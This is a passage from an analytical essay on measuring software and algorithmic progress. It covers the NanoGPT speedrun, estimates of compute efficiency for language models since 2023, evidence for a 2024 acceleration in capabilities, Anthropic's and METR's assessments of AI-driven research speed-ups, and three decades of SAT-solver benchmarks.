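| 41 | 24 October | 2.345 | NorMuon optimiser | Method |

Record 24 looks slower than record 21 because the organisers changed the rules and updated PyTorch in between. Repeating record 21 under the new conditions took 3.014 minutes. Part of the difference came from banning a compiler setting that saved about three seconds of training but needed about 25 minutes of untimed preparation. Compiling the model still adds around seven minutes to a first run, but these aren't counted in the record time.

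### How much came from tools

We can divide the speed-up among the groups by adding the logarithms of the improvements within each group. The total speed-up is 19.7-fold, using 3.014 minutes as the starting point for record 22.

| Group | Records | Combined speed-up | Share of the log speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tools | 4 | 1.65× | 16.8% |
| Lower precision | 2 | 1.06× | 1.8% |
| Contestants' own engineering | 5 | 1.20× | 6.1% |
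| Mixed | 7 | 1.38× | 10.8% |
| Optimiser, architecture and settings | 22 | 6.85× | 64.5% |

Outside tools and lower precision together account for 19% of the log speed-up, but nearly two-thirds of that comes from a single record. The contestant who set it adopted FlexAttention, a PyTorch feature for programming different attention patterns efficiently, and also extended the context from 1,024 tokens to about 64,000. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, regards the record as essentially a migration to the new library, but one could just as reasonably call it a change of architecture that the library made practical. The 19% share would then fall to 7%. If we instead counted all the engineering and mixed records as tooling, the share would rise from 19% to 35%.

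The speedup credited to Muon, the speedrun's best-known invention, similarly depends on which records are counted. The record that introduced it was 1.26 times as fast as the one before. Including the improvements made a week later raises the speedup to 1.41 times, and including the record that split Muon's work among the chips raises it to 1.63. The table counts that last step as engineering, although it would have been useless without Muon. The order of discovery matters too, because the log measures each change only on top of the earlier ones, and the same change might have produced a larger or smaller speedup at another point.

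*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, by a contestant who set many of the 2025 records, gives a separate estimate. It lists improvements from July to early October and attributes about 19 seconds of the savings to machine learning and 9, or 32%, to engineering. Three of those nine seconds are attributed to FlashAttention-3. The record that introduced it saved nearly five seconds, and the changes to document length and attention windows presumably explain the rest. The list also counts 16-bit arithmetic as machine learning, while the table above groups lower precision separately.

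### Seconds against FLOP

According to the log, the 2024 baseline used 10 billion tokens, while a version that took 2 minutes 20 seconds used 0.73 billion. Tokens fell 13.7-fold and time fell 19.3-fold, so on a logarithmic scale, about 88% of the speed-up came from processing less text. The time per token fell only 1.4-fold.

BlinkDL's *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV* preserves an earlier copy of the log, which lists 7.8 minutes and 1.7 billion tokens for November 2024. The time per token was then about the same as at the start, even though the contestants had already gained a 1.33-fold speedup from PyTorch 2.5.0, 16-bit activations and distributing Muon's computation. They had probably used the time saved for methods that learned more from each token but took longer to process it. If so, the faster tools contributed to progress without visibly changing the time per token.

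*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post by one of the researchers behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compares time with FLOP. It estimates that savings other than reductions in FLOP contributed a factor of about 1.1 between 2024 and 2026. If the total speed-up by March 2026 was 31-fold, as METR reports, that is 3% of the speed-up on a log scale. The FLOP estimates came from AI models reading the contest's records, so they could be wrong in places.

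This is hard to reconcile with a tool share of 19% if tools only help by raising utilisation. FlexAttention's record alone was 1.43 times as fast as the previous one. Either much of its gain came from using fewer FLOP, or later changes lowered utilisation again. In the first case, a FLOP series would count most of the gain as algorithmic progress.

### What happened after each new tool

The next table compares progress in the 30 days before and the 30 days after each outside tool was introduced, excluding the record that introduced it, to check whether the tools produced more than level shifts.

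| Tool | Its own record, doublings | 30 days before | 30 days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch 2.5.0 | 0.13 | 1.26 doublings, 4 records | 0.74 doublings, 4 records |
| FlexAttention | 0.52 | 0.74 doublings, 4 records | 0.49 doublings, 5 records |
| PyTorch 2.9, development version | 0.03 | None | 0.04 doublings, 2 records |
| FlashAttention-3 | 0.04 | 0.003 doublings, 1 record | 0.16 doublings, 10 records |

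The two tools from 2024 seem to have produced one-time speedups in a contest where progress was slowing anyway. FlexAttention may have had some further effect, because three of the later records involved new attention windows or masks. Together those three records made training 1.18 times as fast, but they also included other changes, so this is an upper limit on FlexAttention's further effect.

Records came much faster in the month after FlashAttention-3, but the arrival of a keen new contestant explains the timing at least as well as the tool does. That contestant set a first record on 13 July, the same day as the PyTorch upgrade, and then set six of the ten records that followed FlashAttention-3. Most of those ten don't obviously depend on FlashAttention-3, since they concern things such as optimiser updates, data loading and the mixing of neighbouring tokens.

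The overall pace also varied widely. Speed increased at a rate of 5.9 doublings a year up to January 2025, then only 0.5 a year until late October 2025. The record was 77.34 seconds by June 2026, according to a post on Backlist (2026), a site that collects popular posts. That implies about 1.4 doublings a year since October. Because the pace varies this much, a faster month after a release is weak evidence that the release caused the speedup.

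### What a small contest can show

The speedrun has a precise target and unusually good documentation, but it doesn't measure the pace of research. Many early records came from adding techniques that researchers had already published. METR classified the first 77 records and found that directly imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations 3.0 times and new inventions 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, imports account for 55% of the total speedup. When a contest starts with an old recipe, training times will fall quickly while participants catch up with published work, with or without new tools.

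The log also leaves out failures. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a couple of dozen ideas tried in cutting the record from 81.8 seconds to 81.2. Several newer optimisers failed because they needed more than 1,500 steps to warm up, and the whole run was shorter than that. These methods might help in a long training run, so the contest can reject useful ideas as well as reward tricks that work only at this scale.

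Some ideas failed because they forced the software to recompile the model, which took more time than they saved by reducing the arithmetic. A future compiler could remove that delay. If one of these ideas then set a speed record, the record would probably count as an algorithmic improvement, even though someone had already tried the algorithm and only the tool had changed.

Later gains are also small compared with differences between machines. Code that took about 81.8 seconds on the official machine took 85.9 seconds on a rented one with eight chips of the same model, a 5% difference that is larger than any single improvement in records 22 to 41. Using comparable machines for official timings reduces the problem, but anyone combining times from different sources could easily mistake a change of machine for a software gain.

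Large changes of method were still possible after nearly two years. In January 2026, *New Record* (ClassicLarry, 2026) reported saving 5.6 seconds, almost all of it by giving the model information about pairs of neighbouring tokens. That is nearly twice the three seconds attributed to FlashAttention-3.

Most of the gains carry over to a somewhat larger model. The contest has a second track for a model with 350 million parameters, whose baseline took 5.8 hours. Scaling up the recipe from the smaller track cut this to 29.3 minutes in January 2025. That is a 12-fold speed-up, compared with 15-fold on the smaller track at the time. Both models are tiny by current standards, so this doesn't show how the methods would perform in a frontier training run.

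The more serious limitation for studying tooling releases is that the contest began in May 2024, when contestants already had PyTorch, automatic differentiation, fast attention routines and compilers. It can therefore measure the value of upgrading these tools, but not of having them at all.

### Dollars since 2019

Cost figures for training GPT-2 go back further, to 2019, when OpenAI's original run cost about $43,000 according to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2026). By January 2026, he could spend about $73 to train a model that did slightly better on a set of 22 tests. The cost fell about 600-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year, through a combination of better algorithms, data and software and cheaper computing.

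*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates the software gain up to 2024, when Karpathy's replication cost $672. It starts from an original cost of about $50,000, divides by 10 for cheaper hardware and by 3 for needing fewer FLOP, and gets about $1,670. That is roughly 2.5 times $672, though the post gives the factor as 2.25 and attributes it to utilisation and other savings outside FLOP. According to the post, some inputs could be off by a factor of four.

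The hardware figure looks too high. It is based on a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, but in 16-bit arithmetic the chip reaches that only when half the entries in a matrix are zero. For ordinary matrices the peak is about half as high. With that lower peak, hardware would have become only about 5.5 times cheaper per FLOP, and the unexplained gain would be a factor of about 4.5.

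Other estimates disagree even more. According to METR, Whitfill finds a 707-fold speed-up since 2019 on fixed hardware, including gains from 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention, while Hans Gundlach finds a cost reduction of about 75-fold. Both put the improvement in FLOP efficiency at 1.6 to 1.7 times a year, or between 27- and 41-fold over seven years. Dividing by that improvement leaves a gain from other sources of at least 17-fold on Whitfill's figure and about two- to threefold on Gundlach's. The larger figure would mean that FLOP-based estimates omit much of the progress in software. Both comparisons cover the whole period since 2019, so they can't show when the gains came or distinguish steady improvement from a few large jumps.

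## Estimates since 2023 and the search for a break caused by AI tools

Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given language-model result fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Some estimates for the years since then are much higher, including one that is about twenty times as high. Most of the difference comes from what the researchers chose to measure. The newer figures can still look like the trend break that the older data were too weak to show, because AI coding assistants spread during the same years.

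*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates how quickly the training compute needed for a fixed capability score falls. A post that MIRI published in December 2025 is about catch-up, meaning how much less training compute later models need to match a capability after one model reaches it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) start from the price of inference (running a finished model), so they measure the efficiency of inference, not of training.

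| Estimate | Period | Data | Held fixed | Yearly fall in compute or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012 to 2023 | About 231 language models | Accuracy of text prediction | About 3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly 2023 to 2025 | 179 models and 38 benchmarks | Combined capability score | About 6× (1× to 50×) |
| MIRI | March 2023 to September 2025 | Cheapest models to train at each level of a ten-benchmark index | Score on the index | 16× (median) or about 60× (weighted mean) |
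| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Prices of open models | Score on a science or mathematics benchmark | About 3×, for inference |

### How 3 becomes 60

A threefold yearly gain is 1.6 doublings, and a sixtyfold yearly gain is 5.9. The two estimates come from methods that differ in four ways and don't measure the same thing, so the gap between them does not by itself show that progress sped up enormously.

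Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and their data cover only pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. The newer estimates use benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason at length, can raise benchmark scores a lot without improving the prediction of ordinary text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates from benchmark scores that capability at fixed compute rose by 0.297 units a year. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raises capability by 0.168 units, so a year of algorithmic progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The 0.168 figure is an average over three families of Meta's Llama models. Using one family at a time gives a yearly gain of 4×, 5× or 20×.

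The estimate also depends on which models are followed. The factor of 6 comes from the models that were most capable when they came out. Following the models with the best algorithms for their date gives about 9× in the same paper. An appendix uses essentially MIRI's method, drawing a line through the cheapest models at each capability level. The median of those lines is about 10×, with a range from 2× to 400×.

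MIRI's count also leaves out some compute. It includes distilled models but not the compute used to train their teachers. It mostly counts pre-training compute and scores reasoning models at their highest effort, so if a model uses less compute in training but more on longer answers, only the reduction is counted. In the post's own example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, beat it with a tenth of the training compute but cost more to run because it used many more tokens per answer. Longer answers can't explain the whole gain, though, because the two models were already very close before post-training.

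The last step, from 16 to 60, comes from the choice of average. MIRI fitted a separate line for each level of the index and gave weight to nine of the levels. At one of them, a score of 45, the compute needed fell by about 30,000× a year. Removing that level lowers the weighted mean from 57× to 25×, and removing the next-steepest level as well lowers it to 17×, almost the same as the median.

None of these steps requires research to have sped up. The price-based estimate also covers many of the same months as MIRI's and gives about 3×. If two measures can differ this much over the same period, a gap between Ho and colleagues' figure for one period and MIRI's for another can't show that the pace changed. Nor is there much sign of acceleration within MIRI's own series. When the author started the data in July 2024 instead of March 2023, the median was 17× instead of 16×. (The later data are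 part of the full set, so this is only a rough check.)

### The case for a high figure

MIRI's post treats 3× as having always been the wrong figure for catch-up, because it left out post-training, and argues that the data from 2023 to 2025 are inconsistent with that figure. The post doesn't claim to have found a break. Catch-up matters in its own right because it determines how soon many groups can afford to train a model that only one company could afford before. MIRI's figure doesn't measure progress at the frontier, which is a different quantity.

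The author also defends the simple method. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* derives the value of compute from only 12 Llama models, while the catch-up lines use more models and don't require estimating that value. The main estimate also excludes distilled models. The author considers this exclusion unprincipled for measuring catch-up, because developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones. After considering other work, the author estimates 20× a year overall, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

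I find the argument about distillation convincing for catch-up.

This is a poor reason to use the same number for the pace of research, because a small model can learn from a large one only after someone has trained the large one.

In the comments, Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, first blamed the result on two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute. When the author removed both, the weighted mean fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, so Shah withdrew the claim. He still considered the method unreliable, because the lines in different versions of the analysis gave rates from 1.2× to more than 10^16× a year. But he agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up.

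The MIRI author and Shah made similar forecasts despite disagreeing about the method. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025. The MIRI author predicted that within a year some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. Shah predicted about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold reduction.

In a newsletter post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Tadepalli pools four estimates, including the price-based one, and gets about 2.5×, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. These overall estimates run from 1.3 to 4.3 doublings a year. Anyone looking for a doubling of the pace would have to use a single measure, because switching between measures could more than triple the apparent rate.

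### Similar figures that measure different things

Estimates can also agree by accident, without confirming one another. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes compares the threefold training estimate, the threefold price-based estimate and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. All three imply halving times of six to eight months, but Byrnes, who says he is not remotely an expert on the topic, argues that each figure has a different explanation.

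He attributes much of the first figure to the way the transformer's advantage grows with compute. He thinks Amodei's figure may count some gains twice. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their peak speed, then buys more, and communication between the chips lowers utilisation to 40%. Its engineers rewrite the software and get back to 60%, which makes training 1.5 times as fast as it was at the temporary low. An outsider who multiplies this gain by the growth in chips counts the same improvement twice.

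If Byrnes is right, a tooling release can be essential without raising the measured rate, because better software is needed just to keep utilisation constant as hardware changes. He also points out that such gains are limited, because utilisation can't exceed 100% and a number can't take up less than one bit. On a fixed system, faster software should therefore produce level shifts that get smaller over time, not a permanently faster trend.

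Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, beyond the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, have raised training efficiency by a factor of less than 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, he splits the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into a factor of 6 for hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for software optimisation and 8 for data. He chose the factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

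His explanation for the price-based figure is distillation: as the largest models improve, so do the small ones that learn from them. Gundlach and colleagues don't separate out distillation. They multiply token prices by the number of tokens a model used on a benchmark, then fit

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ × time,

where β₂ is the yearly change in price at a fixed score. For models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year on two of the three benchmarks. To remove the effect of competition on profit margins, they looked at open models, which any provider can run. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3×.

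This remainder should include faster software for running models, because the adjustments remove only the effects of competition and hardware. A release like FlashAttention could therefore show up in a price series but not in an operation count. But 19 months of data is too little to compare the rates before and after a release. The rate also depends on the target. Before any adjustment for hardware, prices fell 31-fold a year for models with the highest scores on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, and only 1.7-fold for those with the lowest.

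### The bend in April 2024

The evidence of a break is better for capability than for efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled and regularly updated version of the score from the Rosetta Stone paper. The analysis covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, and 17 of them set a record.

Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the 17 records. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend, leaving out the first and last tenth of the period, and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 afterwards, an increase of 85% to 90%.

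| | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points per year before the bend | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points per year after | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The line with a bend also scored better than a straight line on AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and BIC (47.0 against 50.4), two standard measures that penalise extra parameters and for which lower is better. Its AIC was lower in 90% of random resamples, and its BIC was lower in about 80%.

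Those scores don't fully account for the search over dates, but they give a test statistic of roughly 9.2. Andrews's 5% threshold is 8.68 for a search over the middle 70% of a series and 9.71 for the middle 90%. Epoch AI searched the middle 80%, so the result is borderline. The threshold for a bend in a trend is lower, and the result passes it more comfortably. All these thresholds assume independent errors, which successive records don't have, so the evidence is good but not as strong as it looks.

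Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, including smooth accelerations, on four measures. It fits each curve to earlier data and checks how well the curve predicts the next six months. On three of the measures (the index, METR's task lengths and a set of mathematics tests), the best description was one line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so the data contain both a level shift and a change of slope. Several smooth curves did nearly as well, so the data don't identify a precise growth rate.

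The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which may not suit the skills that recent training has improved. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models were released, so a break could easily go undetected.

Reasoning models are a better explanation for the speed-up than the estimated date suggests. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model in Epoch AI's data, in September 2024, five months after the estimated bend and just outside the interval. But the fitted line can change slope and cannot jump. If reasoning models brought a jump as well as a faster trend, the line would tend to bend before their release to get closer to the models above the jump. No major framework or library on the list of candidate releases came out in April 2024, although the interval is wide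 enough to allow for a gradual effect of coding assistants.

Like the original capability score, the index includes gains from larger training runs, so a bend in the index doesn't establish a change in algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory can also raise a model's score by letting it work longer on each answer. Gundlach and colleagues find that about half of the progress on GPQA-Diamond came with higher spending on inference. Even if the 2024 acceleration is real, we can't say how much of it would remain at constant cost.

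### Looking for an acceleration caused by AI

Developers now look for a trend break caused by their own models. Anthropic's criterion is a sustained twofold speed-up in AI progress that is attributable to AI. Each part is hard to establish. Measuring a twofold speed-up requires a reliable estimate of the earlier rate, a single good model is not enough to show that the speed-up is sustained, and a speed-up from more staff or chips does not count.

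For the benchmark part of the test, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index in its system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) to check whether the trend has become steeper. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey.

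These are self-assessments, and METR (2026), an outside reviewer, judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, the wording and detail of its questions, and people's difficulty in judging how much AI speeds up their work. It also objected that the report overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI can fully automate research.

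The latest finding comes from METR's independent assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Globaia's explainer, METR estimates that progress at the company has about doubled. That is close to Anthropic's threshold, but a doubling counts only if it lasts and AI caused it. METR's benchmark figure is higher than the one in Anthropic's system card, mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR said that the public has to rely on METR's judgment much more than is ideal.

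A few models can make this much difference because a recent break has few data points after it. Suppose an index rises 15 points a year, a new record arrives about every seven weeks, and records typically fall two points from the trend line. With two and a half years of data in total, a test would not have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the slope until about six months after it happened. A test that also allowed for a one-time jump would need about seven and a half months.

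This is much faster than with the historical efficiency data, but it assumes that the pace doubles overnight. The pace is more likely to rise over many months, because researchers adopt AI tools gradually and the models keep changing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests only for a single sharp bend, and its summary on Epoch AI's website recommends methods that can handle more gradual accelerations. The paper's method also raised many false alarms in simulations, which is a particular problem for a test repeated with every new model.

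Anthropic has another, more direct measure. It divides its research and development into 378 categories, weights them by staff time and, with help from its own models, rates how far AI has automated each one. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic publishes only the totals, as Tadepalli notes, so outsiders can't check the ratings or apply them to other companies.

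The share of work that Claude leads doesn't translate directly into a speed-up. If the remaining 74% took as long as before and nobody could skip it, progress would be only 1.35 times as fast even if Claude's share took no time. To double the pace, AI would have to save half of the total time, including some on tasks that people still lead. A comment on a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, applies the same logic to programming. If half of a researcher's time goes on other work that can't be sped up, instant coding can at most double their output.

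More researchers and more compute could bend the trend in the same way as better AI tools. Tadepalli cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year. A steady increase in staff wouldn't necessarily bend the trend, but a faster increase might, and so might moving compute from safety work to improving capabilities. According to Globaia, Anthropic planned a check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities, but dropped the check before METR reached any conclusions on it.

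## SAT solving: old and new solvers on the same machines

Researchers who study the satisfiability problem, or SAT, can often compare an old program with a new one by running the old one again, whereas comparing machine learning methods usually takes an expensive training run. They have done this for programs from three decades, which gives a record of software progress with the hardware held fixed.

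Solving a SAT problem means finding out whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. In the formula (A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C), all three parts, called clauses, are true when A and C are true and B is false, so the formula is satisfiable. Trying every combination works for three variables, but 300 variables have about 10^90 combinations. Engineers use SAT to check chip designs and software, and those formulas can have tens of thousands of variables. Programs called SAT solvers search much more efficiently than trying every combination, but they still can't solve some formulas.

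SAT solving suits this question well because a solver needs no training data and either gives an answer within the time limit or doesn't. Since 1993 most solvers have read formulas in the same file format, so a program from the 1990s can attempt a formula from 2022.

### The time-leap experiment

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested whether new solvers on an old computer would beat old solvers on a new one, an idea they took from a thought experiment about integer programming. The old computer, from 1999, had a 467 MHz Pentium III, and the new one, from 2019, had Xeon processors with speeds up to 3 GHz. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 formulas.

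| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| Siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| *Average of the old solvers* | *53* | *80* |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| *Average of the new solvers* | *94* | *191* |

New solvers on the old computer solved 94 formulas on average, while old solvers on the new computer solved 80. Both combinations solved 124 if we count every formula that at least one of the three solvers in each solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware.

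Compared with old solvers on the old computer, new hardware alone solves 27 more formulas and new solvers alone solve 41 more, but the two together solve 138 more. Averaging over both orders of making the two changes, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for image networks, attributes 55% of the gain to algorithms and 45% to hardware. These percentages don't show that about half of the gain required both.

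One likely reason is that developers write solvers for the computers they have. MapleSAT was the best of the six on the new computer but the worst of the new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suspect that MapleSAT's data structures and tuning suit modern hardware. So even when researchers hold the hardware fixed, an algorithm's measured value depends on which hardware they choose.

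The experiment also leaves out some tooling progress, as with the retrained AlexNet. Both computers ran recent operating systems and compilers, so any old solver with surviving source code benefited from a modern compiler.

*The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) calls the experiment "bogus" because it ignored wrong answers. On one unsatisfiable formula, both Grasp and zChaff reported a solution, zChaff within a tenth of a second. Biere and colleagues found nine conflicting results for the old solvers on the new computer, without counting formulas that only zChaff solved. Nine is small compared with the 240 answers those solvers gave, so "bogus" seems too strong to me. But removing even a few wrong answers would break the tie at 124 in favour of the new solvers.

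Two endpoints can't show a trend break, even if both are measured perfectly. A rise from 80 to 191 formulas solved, out of 200, on the new computer fits steady progress, one big leap or a late acceleration equally well. MiniSat, a solver from 2008, solved 178 on the same computer, which suggests fast progress before 2008 and slow progress afterwards. However, the apparent slowdown could reflect the choice of formulas, which came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, since MiniSat left only 22 of them unsolved.

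### Three decades of winners on one machine

Biere and colleagues covered the years between by collecting most of the winners of the field's competitions, repairing the old code so that it would compile, and running every solver on computers with processors from 2016, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. Their talk *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (2023) adds the 2023 winner and formulas. The table also includes Grasp and Chaff for their historical importance, and BerkMin, which the talk lists among the near-winners.

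| Year | Solver | Main change | Solved, 2011 formulas (of 300) | Solved, 2022 formulas (of 400) | Solved, 2023 formulas (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Boehm1 | Search with backtracking | 19 | 14 | 51 |
| 1997 | Grasp | Clause learning | 35 | 7 | 15 |
| 2001 | Chaff | New data structures and choice of variables | 103 | 47 | 87 |
| 2002 | Limmat | Chaff's ideas in new code | 80 | 49 | 79 |
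| 2003 | BerkMin | More attention to recent clauses | 125 | 77 | 62 |
| 2004 | zChaff | Later version of Chaff | 108 | 32 | 57 |
| 2005 | SatELite with MiniSat | Simplifying the formula first | 156 | 148 | 110 |
| 2006 | MiniSat | Later version of MiniSat | 159 | 147 | 125 |
| 2007 | RSat | Frequent restarts, reuse of earlier values | 166 | 140 | 122 |
| 2008 | MiniSat 2.0 | Simplification and search in one program | 193 | 190 | 141 |
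| 2009 | PrecoSAT | Simplifying during the search | 200 | 173 | 139 |
| 2010 | CryptoMiniSat | More simplification during the search | 200 | 170 | 151 |
| 2011 | Glucose | Better choice of which learned clauses to keep | 212 | 191 | 165 |
| 2012 | Glucose | Later version | 213 | 201 | 156 |
| 2013 | Lingeling | Advanced simplification | 201 | 202 | 158 |
| 2014 | Lingeling | Later version | 203 | 205 | 176 |
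| 2015 | abcdSAT | Lingeling and Glucose combined | 219 | 222 | 174 |
| 2016 | MapleCOMSPS | Alternating between two search modes | 217 | 237 | 181 |
| 2017 | MapleLCMDist | Shortening learned clauses | 236 | 237 | 193 |
| 2018 | Successor of MapleLCMDist | A second way of backtracking | 231 | 237 | 189 |
| 2019 | Successor of the 2018 winner | Removing duplicate clauses | 235 | 245 | 203 |
| 2020 | Kissat | Local search, more aggressive simplification | 242 | 276 | 220 |
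| 2021 | Kissat-MAB | More stable choice of variables | 245 | 284 | 223 |
| 2022 | Kissat-MAB-HyWalk | Random walks | 249 | 281 | 232 |
| 2023 | SBVA-CaDiCaL | Extra variables that shorten the formula | 235 | 272 | 285 |

The series contradicts the claim, which Biere and colleagues attribute to two prominent SAT researchers, that the field had gone nearly two decades without a major breakthrough in performance. They see jumps every three to five years with slow progress in between. (As they acknowledge, all of them take part in the competitions or help to run them, so they have an interest in finding progress.)

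The table counts solved formulas, so it can show when solvers suddenly handled many more of them, but it can't give a doubling time. The last formulas in a set may be far harder than the first, so ten more solved in 2020 could be a larger advance than ten more in 2005.

### The same jump on different formulas

The next table compares each of five solvers with the best earlier solver in the series rather than the previous year's winner, because some winners, such as zChaff in 2004, did worse than their predecessors.

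| Formulas from | 2005: SatELite with MiniSat | 2008: MiniSat 2.0 | 2016: MapleCOMSPS | 2020: Kissat | 2023: SBVA-CaDiCaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 (100 formulas) | +16 | +3 | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| 2011 (300) | +31 | +27 | No gain | +6 | No gain |
| 2019 (400) | +87 | +31 | +26 | +24 | No gain |
| 2020 (400) | +36 | +23 | +17 | +42 | No gain |
| 2021 (400) | +49 | +46 | +17 | +32 | No gain |
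| 2022 (400) | +71 | +42 | +15 | +31 | No gain |
| 2023 (400) | +23 | +16 | +5 | +17 | +53 |

Only the 2005 gain is large on every set. Kissat's gain in 2020 ranges from zero on the 2002 formulas to 42 on the 2020 formulas. The gain varies most for the 2023 winner, which solved 53 more of the 2023 formulas than any earlier winner but did worse than the 2022 winner on all six older sets.

Competitors supply many of the formulas under a rule known as "bring your own benchmarks". The talk suggests that in 2023 several teams submitted hard combinatorial formulas that suited their own new techniques. CaDiCaL's 2019 version, which did not win that year's competition, solved 256 of the 2023 formulas, more than any Kissat version. Comparing the 2023 winner with this older solver instead of with earlier winners removes nearly half of the 2023 jump.

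Developers also tune their solvers on past competitions. The 2022 winner beat the 2021 winner 290 to 284 on the 2021 formulas, which its developers could have used for tuning. On the 2022 formulas, which neither team had seen, the 2022 winner lost 281 to 284.

Biere and colleagues reject the charge that recent formulas favour recent solvers, because newer solvers also win on the 2011 formulas. This shows that the progress is real, but its size depends heavily on the formulas. From the 2011 winner to the 2022 winner, the number of formulas solved rises by 7% on the 2002 set, 17% on the 2011 set, 47% on the 2022 set and 98% on the 2020 set.

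The choice of benchmark set can even reverse the direction of a trend break. Between 2005 and 2014, the best winner so far solved 6.3 more formulas each year on both the 2011 and the 2022 sets. Between 2014 and 2020, the yearly gain fell to 4.8 on the 2011 set but rose by nearly 90%, to 11.8, on the 2022 set. The slowdown on the 2011 set may be partly due to running out of solvable formulas, because the best solvers had already solved 71% of that set by 2014.

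Results differ again when SAT solvers are used for optimisation problems. Biere and colleagues cite a study in which winners from 2016 to 2020 did no better than MiniSat, except on two families of problems.

### Tools, algorithms and the timing of the jumps

Several changes in SAT solving's tools and infrastructure resemble tooling releases in machine learning. The shared DIMACS file format saved researchers from translating formulas for every solver. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas et al., 2025) reports that there were three competitions in the 1990s and that the regular series began in 2002. MiniSat gave everyone a short, readable solver to modify.

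Two later changes made solvers easier to trust. Anyone can check a claimed solution by putting it into the formula, but a claim that no solution exists needs a proof. In the 2010s, researchers developed compact proofs that a separate program can check. The other change was automated testers, which generate many small cases to find mistakes in a solver. Fleury and Kaufmann (2024), in *Life span of SAT techniques*, say CaDiCaL's built-in checker and tester make it easy to add a new technique.

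| Change | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DIMACS format | 1993 | Fichte and colleagues |
| Competitions | 1992, 1993 and 1996; regular from 2002 | Codel and colleagues |
| MiniSat | Appeared in 2003; earliest version still online is from 2005 | Biere and colleagues; Fichte and colleagues |
| Proofs | Compact formats in the 2010s; mandatory in the competition by 2023 | Biere and colleagues, for 2023 |
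| Automated testing | No single date; built into CaDiCaL by 2023 | Fleury and Kaufmann |
| CaDiCaL as a common base for small modifications | 2021 | Fleury and Kaufmann |

Clause learning and Chaff's main ideas belong in a different category. When a series of choices leads to a contradiction, a solver with clause learning identifies the choices that caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination. Chaff's data structures let the solver watch just two entries in each clause, so it can ignore most clauses when a variable changes. These data structures mainly make the same search run faster, as a good library would, but their inventors built them into one solver instead of releasing them as a tool.

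On the 2011 formulas, Grasp solved 35 and Chaff solved 103. This jump came eight years after DIMACS and a year before the regular competitions began, so neither date fits it well. A shared format could have helped Chaff's developers test their ideas, but the series has too few solvers from the 1990s to show a gradual effect.

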